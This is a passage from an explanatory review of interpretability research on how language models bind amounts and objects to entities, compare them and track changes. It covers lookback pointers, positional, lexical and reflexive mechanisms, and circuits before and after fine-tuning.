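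1. It takes the order of the character and the container from the question (both second), finds the drink whose address has the same order numbers, and retrieves that drink's own order number. It now has "second drink" but not yet "coffee".
2. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

The evidence for the intermediate step comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story with the characters and containers in reverse order and new drinks, so that the answer, tea, was now the first drink in the text. They then copied the vector at the last token from this story into the run on the original, one layer at a time. When they copied it beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the word itself. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer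 is the first drink in the original story and doesn't appear in the second, so the copied vector must have encoded something like "first drink". If it had encoded "Carla's drink", the model would still have answered "coffee", the correct answer to the original story.

Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the result describes only how the model succeeds. The values in these stories were drinks. If the same account applies to the apples, the model would first retrieve "second amount" and then the 4.

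If Alice has both apples and dollars, the pointer also has to specify the kind of thing. Dai and colleagues, who found the grid of people and relations described in the previous section, tested this with questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is Berlin, where Jose lives. The relation comes from the example and the person from the name "Jose". When they shifted the vector at the example city by one step along the grid's relation axis, the score of the original answer fell and that of Jose's answer for the next relation rose. They conclude that the model combines the person and relation coordinates at the last token and looks for the value in that cell, though they did not test this with amounts.

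### Three kinds of pointer

Order is enough to tell two characters apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied texts with up to 20 groups, each a set of things that belong together in one clause, such as a person and a food. They found that the pointer at the last token can contain three kinds of information.

With the positional mechanism, the pointer gives the group's place in the list. If Tim is in the fourth group, the model retrieves the food from the fourth group. With the lexical mechanism, the pointer contains the name from the question, and the model retrieves the food from the group that contains "Tim".

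The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which some questions require. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because information flows only forwards. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name with "tea" attached. Instead, it places a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" comes up again in the question, the model copies this pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last token and follows it to "Tim".

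In an ordinary text all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like this one:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
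| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. A pointer that means "group 2" should produce "jam", because the original's second group contains "jam". A pointer that means "Ann" should produce "ale", and a pointer to "pie" should produce "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

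The answer "pie" is ambiguous, though, since the copied vector might already contain the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text's answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier vector must have held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original text, and the later one held the answer.

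They also blocked attention between selected tokens in Gemma-2-2b-it, the smallest of their models. When a question needed the reflexive pointer, accuracy fell to 6% if the key word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence or to the token right after that occurrence. When the lexical mechanism was available, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the key word could not attend to any of the people or things in the text. The model can therefore build a lexical pointer from the key word alone, but it has to retrieve a reflexive pointer from the text first.

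The lookback account and the three mechanisms are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. A lookback matches a pointer with an address, and the mechanisms are the kinds of information that the pointer and address can share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present their work as a study of the pointers in lookbacks. The two accounts differ on how much order explains. Prakash and colleagues' result with the beer is what we would expect from a positional pointer, but in a story with two characters, one is always at the start of the list and the other at the end.

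### Blurred positions in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their genres and their instruments. Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it also did eight more, on topics such as drinks, laboratory experiments and sports. None of the ten tasks used amounts as values.

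With 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one the pointer indicated. The pointer apparently gives only an approximate position there.

The other mechanisms make up for this, and which one does so depends on the answer's position in its group. The lexical mechanism contributes most when the answer comes last, as in "What does Tim love?", and the reflexive mechanism contributes most when it comes first. Both contribute when it comes in between. The pattern was much the same in all nine models.

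Longer lists also make longer texts, so text length could have been the cause. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the text with 20 groups. The results for the padded lists were still much like those for short lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. The blurring increased steadily as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20.

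They then combined the mechanisms in one formula. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The score of group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here N is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. The terms in square brackets are 1 for the group indicated and 0 for every other group. The lexical and reflexive pointers therefore each add to the score of one group, while the positional pointer raises the scores of group p and its neighbours. Gur-Arieh and colleagues learned the weights w and the width σ from the results of swaps like the one above, covering all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a list of 20.

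The paper reports 95% agreement between the formula's predictions and the model's output. This is an average similarity of 0.95 between their probability distributions over the 20 groups, where 1 means identical, not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. The figure is for Gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, but the formula did about as well on a second task and with Qwen2.5-7b-it.

| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model's output |
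|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact positional pointer | 0.85 |
| An exact positional pointer alone | 0.44 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 |

An exact positional pointer on its own does worse than giving every group equal probability, since it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. But the swaps are designed to make the three pointers disagree. In a separate test on the music task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, and the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. So a blurred position need not produce a wrong answer in an ordinary story.

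Long stretches of irrelevant text may weaken this safeguard. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence. When the filler totalled about 10,000 tokens, positional information also nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. Arithmetic word problems are usually far shorter than the texts in this experiment.

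### A story with five owners

In a story where Alice has 7 apples, Bob has 4, Carol has 9, Dan has 2 and Eve has 6, each amount comes after its owner. We can therefore infer from the experiments with words that the lexical mechanism should be the main support for the positional one.

| Question about | Where the positional pointer leads | What should carry the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, first | Clearly to the 7 | Mainly her position |
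| Carol, third | To the 9, with some weight on the 4 and the 2 | Her position together with her name |
| Eve, fifth | Clearly to the 6 | Mainly her position |

Carol's position should be much less blurred than that of the tenth of 20 groups, so the model may have little need to correct it using her name. But if the model picks a wrong number for her, it should be more likely to pick Bob's 4 or Dan's 2 than Alice's 7 or Eve's 6, because Bob and Dan are next to her. The size of the numbers wouldn't matter, as with markers that lie close together.

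The wording can change which mechanism is available. In "There are 9 apples in Carol's basket", the number comes before the name, so the vector at "9" can't contain "Carol". By the same reasoning as for "Who loves tea?", the model would need a reflexive pointer, which it would place at Carol's name and retrieve when the question mentions her.

An event such as "Alice gives Carol 3" complicates the search further. In the experiments each name appeared in only one group, but after this event Carol's name appears in two clauses with different numbers. A lexical pointer that contains only "Carol" would match both clauses, and it is unclear what counts as her place in the list. Position may still play a part, since *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes attention heads that pass on positional information in texts where objects are put into boxes.

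### Information about the previous owner

So far, each search has ended at a token in the owner's clause. But the vectors in Bob's clause may also contain information about Alice. In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey found that a single token can hold information about both the current entity and the one before it, in two separate "slots".

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. At every full stop, a probe had to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe contained several linear classifiers and, for each character, a component that set how much to rely on each classifier. They did not specify which classifier should handle which character.

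The model stores a trait such as "patient" in more than one way, so a probe reads it better with several classifiers. The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, while guessing would give about 7%. One of the four classifiers specialized in the character being described and another in the character just before. The weights of these two were almost uncorrelated, which means that they read the same traits from different directions in the vector. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's quite reliably. Earlier characters' traits were much harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained detectable far into the text.

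To see what the model uses the slots for, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They asked "Who came after Alice?" and replaced the vectors at the characters who follow Alice and another person with vectors from a list in which Alice and that other person had traded places. The model's preference shifted towards the name that was correct in the other list. Bob's tokens evidently carry the information that the previous character is Alice, which helps the model find Bob.

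The model also uses the prior-entity slot to detect contradictions between neighbouring characters. When Bogdan and Lindsey added a direction meaning "the previous character is uncool" to the vector at Bob's "cool", the model became more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits. This happened when they added the direction to the input of the component that processes each token separately, but not when they added it to the keys and values that later tokens read through attention. The model therefore seems to compare Alice with Bob while processing Bob's token.

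But the model does not use this slot to look up facts about one person. For the questions "Is anyone tall?" and "What is the tall character's name?", changing the vectors at Alice's tokens changed the answer, while changing those at Bob's had almost no effect, even though the probe could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. So if one of Bob's tokens holds a copy of Alice's 7, the model might not use it either when asked about her apples.

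### "Bob has three more than Alice"

A comparison requires information about two people. If Alice has 7 apples and "Bob has three more than Alice", Bob has 10, but 10 isn't in the text. Even a perfect search for a number next to his name would return 3, which is neither person's amount.

When the model processes "three", it has not yet read "more than Alice", so the vector there can't show that the number is a difference. The model can calculate Bob's total of 10 only at a later token. There, it could get the 7 by looking back from the second mention of "Alice" to the first, as it would to answer a question. It might instead find a copy of the 7 in the prior-entity slot and combine it with the 3 at that token, much as it compares two neighbours' traits. Or it might leave the comparison unresolved until it reaches the question about Bob's amount.

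The prior-entity slot would help only if Alice is the last person mentioned before Bob. If the story describes Carol's 9 apples in between, the slot should contain Carol's information, and using it would give Bob 12. Bogdan and Lindsey tested traits, not amounts, and deciding whether two traits conflict is a different task from adding two numbers. Their results suggest that a model could use this slot as a shortcut, but don't show that it does.

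Writing out the steps would remove much of the difficulty, because a model that has written "Bob has 10 apples" can find the amount through the current-entity slot in that clause. Splitting sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" also helped. Most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

### "How many do they have together?"

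For this question, a model has to work out who "they" are, retrieve an amount for each of them and add the amounts. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how models refer to groups of people, which is relevant to the first task. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", and examined how the model chooses between "them" and "her". For comparison, they used sentences with "Mary and her bike", after which "them" is unlikely because people don't usually wave at bikes.

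They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from the comparison sentences and measured how much the probability of "them" fell. In Qwen3-1.7B, this led them to three kinds of heads:

| Kind of head | Layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | 13 | Attends from a pronoun to the person it refers to, e.g. from "he" to "John" |
| Plurality formation | 17 (strongest head) | Attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" and passes on that it forms a group |
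| Pronoun selection | 23 | Attends from the last token to the members of the group and influences the choice of pronoun directly |

The plurality formation head is selective. In "Mary and her bike", its attention stops at "her" and leaves out "bike". When Dang and colleagues replaced "and" with "with", the head gave almost no attention to the second person, and the models became less likely to choose a plural pronoun. Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium have similar heads, judging by their attention patterns.

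When the question in a word problem contains "they", the model has to interpret a plural pronoun rather than choose one. The closest evidence is a small test in which Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the sentence. The pronoun interpretation head then attended from "them" to the whole phrase, most strongly to "and" and "sister". A similar head could link "they" to Alice and Bob. But Dang and colleagues studied only names joined in one phrase, and in "Alice has 7 apples. Bob has 4", the names are in separate sentences with no "and" between them. If the question uses "Alice and Bob" instead of "they", the model has no pronoun to interpret.

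These heads identify the group but do not retrieve any amounts, so the model still needs a lookback for each person. It could use different heads or one head that divides its attention. With one head, the model would retrieve a mixture of the vectors at the 7 and the 4, which it would still have to turn into 11.

A correct total is also weak evidence that a model has found the right people. In the apple story, a model can get 11 by adding the two starting amounts, without accounting for the gift or working out who "they" are. The test is harder if the story also includes Carol, who has 9 apples, and the question is how many Alice and Bob have together. The answer is still 11, but a model that adds everyone's apples will get 20.

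## How training and fine-tuning change entity tracking

Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specialized collection, such as conversations, computer code or arithmetic. In one experiment, fine-tuning on arithmetic made a model better at finding which object is in which box, even though the task requires no calculation.

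Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, attributed this improvement largely to attention heads that already did the same job before fine-tuning. (Nikhil Prakash also led the lookback study in the previous section, which came a year later.)

### Four groups of attention heads

The text in their task lists seven objects in seven boxes, starting with "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". There are no events, so the model only has to bind each object to its box and select the right object. None of the values are amounts.

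Prakash and colleagues began with Llama-7B, a base model, which means that it had received no fine-tuning. They looked for its circuit for this task, a small set of components that can do the task without the rest. Their method, path patching, is a more precise form of activation patching that changes only the signal one component sends to another. They took the replacement signal from a run on a text with different boxes, objects and question, and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer:

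score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75. A lower score means that the answer depends more on that signal. They first identified the heads that influence the answer directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on backwards through the model. This gave four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

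| Group | Heads | Where they work | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The "F" in the list | Information about the clause with the apple |
| Position detectors | 20 | The "F" in the question | The right object's position |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | The same position, for use in the search |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | The object itself, "apple" |

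The value fetchers use the position to set their queries, attend to "apple" and copy it to the last token. They take the object from its own token, not from the box's label.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether each group of heads carries an object or its position by copying the heads' output from one text into another. In one pair of texts, the first has a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X. The second has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. Copying the output from the second text into the first should produce "computer" if the heads carry the object, and "cross", the third object in the first text, if they carry its position. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers are named for the tokens they attend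 to, and their function remained unclear.

A third test checked whether heads carry the box's label, but the label played little part. This result fits the previous section's findings on pointers, since a lexical pointer doesn't work when the object comes before its box.

The circuit alone matches Llama-7B's accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the intact model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Without the value fetchers, the circuit alone got nothing right but the full model still got 19%, so heads outside the circuit must also contribute, or take over when the usual ones are missing.

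### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B had further training on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had both trained on synthetic arithmetic expressions, but Goat used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, while FLoat's training changed the original weights. The researchers then ran the same set of heads in each model. They also identified a separate circuit in Goat and ran that in all four:

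| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads alone | Goat's 175 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised entity-tracking accuracy by 16 percentage points, while fine-tuning on conversations barely changed it. The 72 attention heads that track entities in Llama recover 88% to 89% of the arithmetic-tuned models' accuracy, and they perform better with the tuned weights than with Llama's original weights. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved heads that already tracked entities, although the rest of the gain requires other heads.

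Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds heads to the circuit, and describe Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of Llama's. The overlap is substantial but not complete:

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

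A quarter of the heads in Llama's circuit, most of them value fetchers, are not in the same group in Goat's circuit. FLoat's circuit also has 175 heads and shares 54 with Llama's. In both fine-tuned models, the new heads are spread across all four groups, and those whose functions the researchers could identify have the same functions as the original heads.

The increase from 72 to 175 is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose the number of candidate heads by hand. They started with 90 for Llama and 200 for each arithmetic-tuned model, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%. For the structure readers, they started with 5 in Llama and 40 in Goat. None of Llama's 5 were removed, so starting with more might well have produced a larger group.

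Goat's circuit also works in Llama. With only the circuit's 175 heads active, Llama reached 77%, up from its usual 66%, although its weights had not changed. Some of the "added" heads must therefore have been useful before the arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama also has heads that work against the right answer, and that removing them helped. If so, fine-tuning may have worked partly by reducing interference rather than by building new mechanisms.

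### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. It runs two models on the same text, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two texts.

Suppose Llama wrongly answers "computer" for the text about the apple in box F, while Goat answers "apple". The researchers run Llama again, but replace the output of one group of heads with the output of the corresponding heads in Goat. If Llama now answers "apple", the replacement contains something that Llama's own heads failed to provide. Repeating this over many texts shows how much of the difference in accuracy each group can make up. The method only works if the two models still encode information in compatible ways, which isn't guaranteed after fine-tuning but was true of Llama and Goat.

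Replacing the output of Llama's value fetchers with output from either Goat or FLoat raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fully tuned model. Replacing the position transmitters' output also raised accuracy substantially, but by less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved both the retrieval of the object and the position information that guides this retrieval.

The first of these results doesn't show that the value fetchers themselves improved. They output the object, so patching their output into Llama nearly gives Llama the other model's answer. If Goat finds the right object more often because an earlier step gives its value fetchers a more accurate position, the patch will transfer that advantage too. The position transmitter result is more informative because Llama's own value fetchers still have to find the object. They do so more often with Goat's position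 information, so at least part of the improvement happens before retrieval.

Researchers could use the same method on the apple story from the first section. If a base model answers that Bob starts with 7 apples, and its tuned version correctly answers 4, they could patch the heads that pass on Bob's position and see whether the base model then retrieves the 4. Nobody seems to have tried this with amounts. Prakash and colleagues studied one task without events, in four models that all derive from Llama-7B, and they note that more tasks and models are needed to show whether fine-tuning usually preserves a mechanism.

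### Evidence from other models and tasks

Oh and Demberg, whose study of Gemma and Llama models is discussed in the section on binding, found a related circuit for a task in which two of three boxes swap their contents. They used the groups above to guide their interpretation but selected the heads anew. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. This partly replicates the earlier finding, since a small number of heads with similar roles also accounts for most of the accuracy in newer models. But all four of their models were already instruction-tuned, and they did not compare any of them with its base version, so their results don't show what fine-tuning changes.

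*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies arithmetic itself and gives a different picture of fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work looked at tasks that models could already do, or used general training data, so fine-tuning may have needed to do little more than strengthen what was already there. They chose tasks that their models did badly at first, including addition, multiplication, number sequences and least common multiples, and trained the models directly on them. They compared the circuits at ten checkpoints during training.

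The components of the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as fast. The changes were concentrated in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues describe an old circuit with some additions. Part of the difference between components and connections is expected, since a component that loses most of its connections still belongs to the circuit if one remains. Even so, a comparison that only lists heads, like the one between Llama and Goat, could miss much of the rewiring.

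The two studies need not conflict. Both trained models on arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues tested them on finding an object in a list, not on arithmetic. Word problems require both finding values and calculating with them, and training on arithmetic could reorganize the circuit for calculation while only improving the one for finding values.

### Code, mathematics and instructions

The most direct challenge to the benefit of arithmetic training comes from a test that includes events, such as objects moving between boxes. Kim and Schuster introduced this original version of the box task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). They concluded that pretraining on text alone did not bring out the ability to track the objects, and suspected that models also needed code. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*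 (2024) by comparing pairs of models that, according to the models' developers, differed only in additional training.

Each text describes seven boxes and then 1 to 12 events, such as removing the car from Box 0 or moving the map from Box 6 to Box 2. The model has to list what each box contains at the end. Kim and colleagues sorted the results by the number of events that affected a given box. If none did, the model can simply copy the original description, so only boxes with at least one event test whether it keeps track of changes. One of their pairs was Llama-7B and FLoat:

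| Correct answers | Llama-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No event affected the box | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| At least one event | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| All boxes | 28.7% | 27.6% |

The 16-point gain almost disappeared. Neither model did better on boxes with events than a baseline that randomly chooses up to three of the objects mentioned together with the box. FLoat did worse than Llama on boxes without events, where Prakash and colleagues had found the improvement.

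Differences in wording probably explain why Llama got 98% of the unchanged boxes right in one study and 66% in the other. Kim and colleagues' descriptions and answers both use the form "Box 0 contains the car", and the prompt includes two worked examples. Prakash and colleagues put the object first in the list to prevent the model from just continuing a phrase it had seen. Arithmetic training may therefore help only with a particular kind of lookup. It evidently did not give FLoat a general ability to follow changes.

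Other mathematical training was not much more helpful. The base model Mistral mostly did better than a version with extra training on 1.8 million solutions to mathematical problems. Code Llama 34B scored 45.5% on boxes with events, and Llemma 34B, which is the same model with additional training on mathematics, scored 47.9%.

Training on code made a clearer difference. Additional code training consistently improved results on boxes with events in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, but the gains were small in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in Google's Gemma. The amount of code may matter as well as model size, since DeepSeek's code model had trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama on 500 billion. Kim and Schuster had suggested that code trains tracking because writing a program requires knowing the current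 values of its variables.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison between code and mathematics isn't quite fair. The set of solutions used to train Mistral was far smaller than the set of code used to train Code Llama. DeepSeek's model trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematics, which is closer in size, but it had already trained on code and so may have had less to gain.

Kim and colleagues also tested alignment tuning, which makes models more useful in conversation by training them on instructions or on people's preferences between answers. It improved base models, especially smaller ones. Its effect on models already trained on code was mixed, though the best model in the study, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, had both kinds of training and reached 64.9% accuracy on boxes affected by events.

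Some of this improvement may be in how models answer rather than in how they track. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) separates the two by testing models on short stories in two ways. In one story, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves the bookmark to a drawer. In the explicit test, the model has to name where the bookmark is. In the implicit test, the model gets no question, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to two continuations, one in which Lila later takes the bookmark from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place.

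Instruction tuning raised the scores of OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, by up to 52 percentage points on the explicit test. It did not consistently help on the implicit test, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that instruction tuning helps models express what they track but does not improve the tracking. Better expression could also account for some of the gains in the box task, where a model has to produce a complete list.

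The study's results also cast doubt on the need for code training or large models. On the implicit test, where guessing would give 50%, the accuracy of Pythia models rose steadily from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The version with 410 million parameters matched the human average of 79.3%. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano in a bag, changed accuracy by at most 3 points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go where. But the training data of both model families included some code, so the study can't show whether the models would have succeeded without it.

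These stories are easier than they may seem. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation mentions a place that isn't in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking anything. The right place is always in the text, usually in the last sentence about the object, whereas in a word problem a model has to calculate Bob's amount after the gift. The human score comes from people who had 40 seconds to read and 15 seconds to respond.

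In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a high score. No published study seems to have isolated its effect on entity tracking. Kim and colleagues grouped models trained with human feedback together with models alignment-tuned by other methods. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing before they answer. If such a model followed amounts better, it could be because it keeps better track of them internally or because it writes them down.

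### Does tracking limit accuracy on word problems?

Prakash and colleagues' results don't show that models get word problems wrong because they lose track of who has what, or that arithmetic training helps by fixing this. Whether arithmetic training improves tracking is itself uncertain, since FLoat's advantage did not carry over to the original box task. Neither study tested Goat or FLoat on word problems, so we can't tell from them whether these models got better at solving such problems.

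Even if they did, better tracking need not be the cause, because arithmetic training should also improve calculation. A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose a solver tracks the amounts correctly with probability t, calculates correctly with probability c, and the two are independent. It then solves a share t × c of the problems. The values of t below are the accuracies of Llama and Goat on the box task, and the values of c are invented:

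| | t | c | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before arithmetic training | 0.66 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Only tracking improves | 0.82 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Only calculation improves | 0.66 | 0.95 | 63% |
| Both improve | 0.82 | 0.95 | 78% |

In this example, tracking and the score both improve, but most of the gain in score comes from calculation. If c had been 0.95 from the start, the same improvement in tracking would account for the entire gain. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the score on word problems.

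A better test would give the model each problem both as a story and as a bare calculation, such as 25 + 13 for the carrot story from the first section. If a model gets the calculation right but the story wrong, its difficulty is in following the story. Wrong answers of 12 or 59 would match tracking mistakes in the first section's table, while 37 looks more like an addition error.

To connect this with arithmetic training, researchers would have to run the test before and after fine-tuning, and compare the result with equally long training on another subject. Vicuna is a useful but imperfect control, because its conversations differed from Goat's exercises in much more than subject. Cross-model patching, which copies activations from the tuned model into the base model, could show which improvement matters. If patching the heads that retrieve the starting amounts makes the base model solve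 nearly as many problems as the tuned one, retrieval was the main obstacle. The patch would have to be limited to the starting amounts, because any later vector might already contain the tuned model's answer.

### How binding emerges during training

Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already bind entities to values to some extent. To see how this ability develops, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer (37.8 million parameters) from scratch and examined it during training. It learned to run short programs, each with 16 assignments and a question. For example, if a program includes the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the question is the value of z, the answer is 8.

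This corresponds to a story in which Alice has 8 apples, Bob has as many as Alice, and Carol has as many as Bob. The values are numbers, so the task is closer to word problems than tasks about objects in boxes are. But each number is a single digit, and the model never has to calculate with them.

The model went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
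| 0 to 800 | 12% | Answers with a digit, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favours the number in the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | Follows the assignments to the right number |

The shortcut in the second phase worked so well because Wu and colleagues favoured long chains of assignments when they generated the programs, and the number at the start of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program. Collections of word problems also allow shortcuts, as the first section described.

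The researchers then used activation patching to see how the number reaches the answer in the finished model. In most programs, it moves along the chain in the middle layers, from the 8 to the line q = b, then to z = q, and then to the question. But when the answer is in the first line, the number often goes straight to the last token after the first layer. The model still has the old shortcut, and the general method overrides it when the two give different answers. So a model with nearly perfect accuracy can use a shortcut on some problems and follow the assignments on others.

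Li and Webb found that varied training data matters more than a network's design in getting it to learn the general method. They trained small networks on several tasks, one of which used sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so a network couldn't memorize the pairs. To measure how far a network relied on binding IDs, they intervened on these markers and counted how often the answer switched to the other pair's attribute. It switched in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of only 5 tokens, and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies.

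The researchers also varied how many tokens always played the same role. The intervention worked every time when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each token appeared in just one of those roles during training. In a related task, continuing a pattern such as ABA or ABB, the corresponding success rate fell from 98% to almost zero, although accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed close to perfect. The networks had learned another way to get the right answers, and those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles.

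With enough training, networks with a small vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens also developed abstract markers. They first solved the pattern task with a method based on simple statistics, and the markers appeared only long after accuracy had levelled off. Abstract markers did not require the transformer design, since a network without attention also learned both tasks with them, though it needed about twice as many training steps on the pattern task.

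Word problems resemble the condition with fixed roles, because names are always owners and numbers are always amounts. A network trained only on word problems might therefore have little need for abstract markers. But language models also learn from many other kinds of text, and large ones use binding IDs for people and countries, whose roles are just as fixed. The networks studied by Wu and colleagues and by Li and Webb were each trained on a single artificial task, so neither study can show when a full-sized language model learns to bind amounts to their owners, or which training texts lead it to do so.

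## What happens inside a model when a state changes

Most of the experiments so far used texts in which nothing changes. Each object stays in its box, and each person stays in their country. In a word problem, events change the amounts. Once Alice has given Bob 3 apples, the pairs the model formed at the start of the story, 7 with Alice and 4 with Bob, are out of date. A model can deal with this in two ways.

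A model that tracks incrementally computes the new state after each event, before it reaches the question. If Alice has 7 and Bob has 4, the model's vectors already contain 4 for Alice and 7 for Bob by the end of the sentence "Alice gives Bob 3." A model that defers aggregation leaves the 7, the 4 and the 3 uncombined until the question mentions Bob, then gathers the numbers that concern him and adds them.

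A correct answer doesn't show whether the model adds 4 + 3 when it reads about the gift or when it reads the question, because the result is 7 either way. Asking about Alice in a separate prompt doesn't help either, because a model that waits for the question would calculate 7 − 3 then.

### What each method predicts

The two methods make different predictions about the vectors between the gift and the question. The second story from the first section, in which Bob starts with 12 apples and Alice gives him 5, can separate them:

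| Test on the first story | Incremental tracking | Deferred aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the full stop after the gift | Finds 4 for Alice and 7 for Bob | Finds no finished amounts |
| Copy in the vector at that full stop from the second story | Answer changes to 17 | Answer stays at 7, or becomes 9 if the full stop carries the size of the gift |
| Copy in Bob's starting amount and hold the rest of the story's vectors fixed | Answer stays at 7 | Answer changes to 12 + 3 = 15 |

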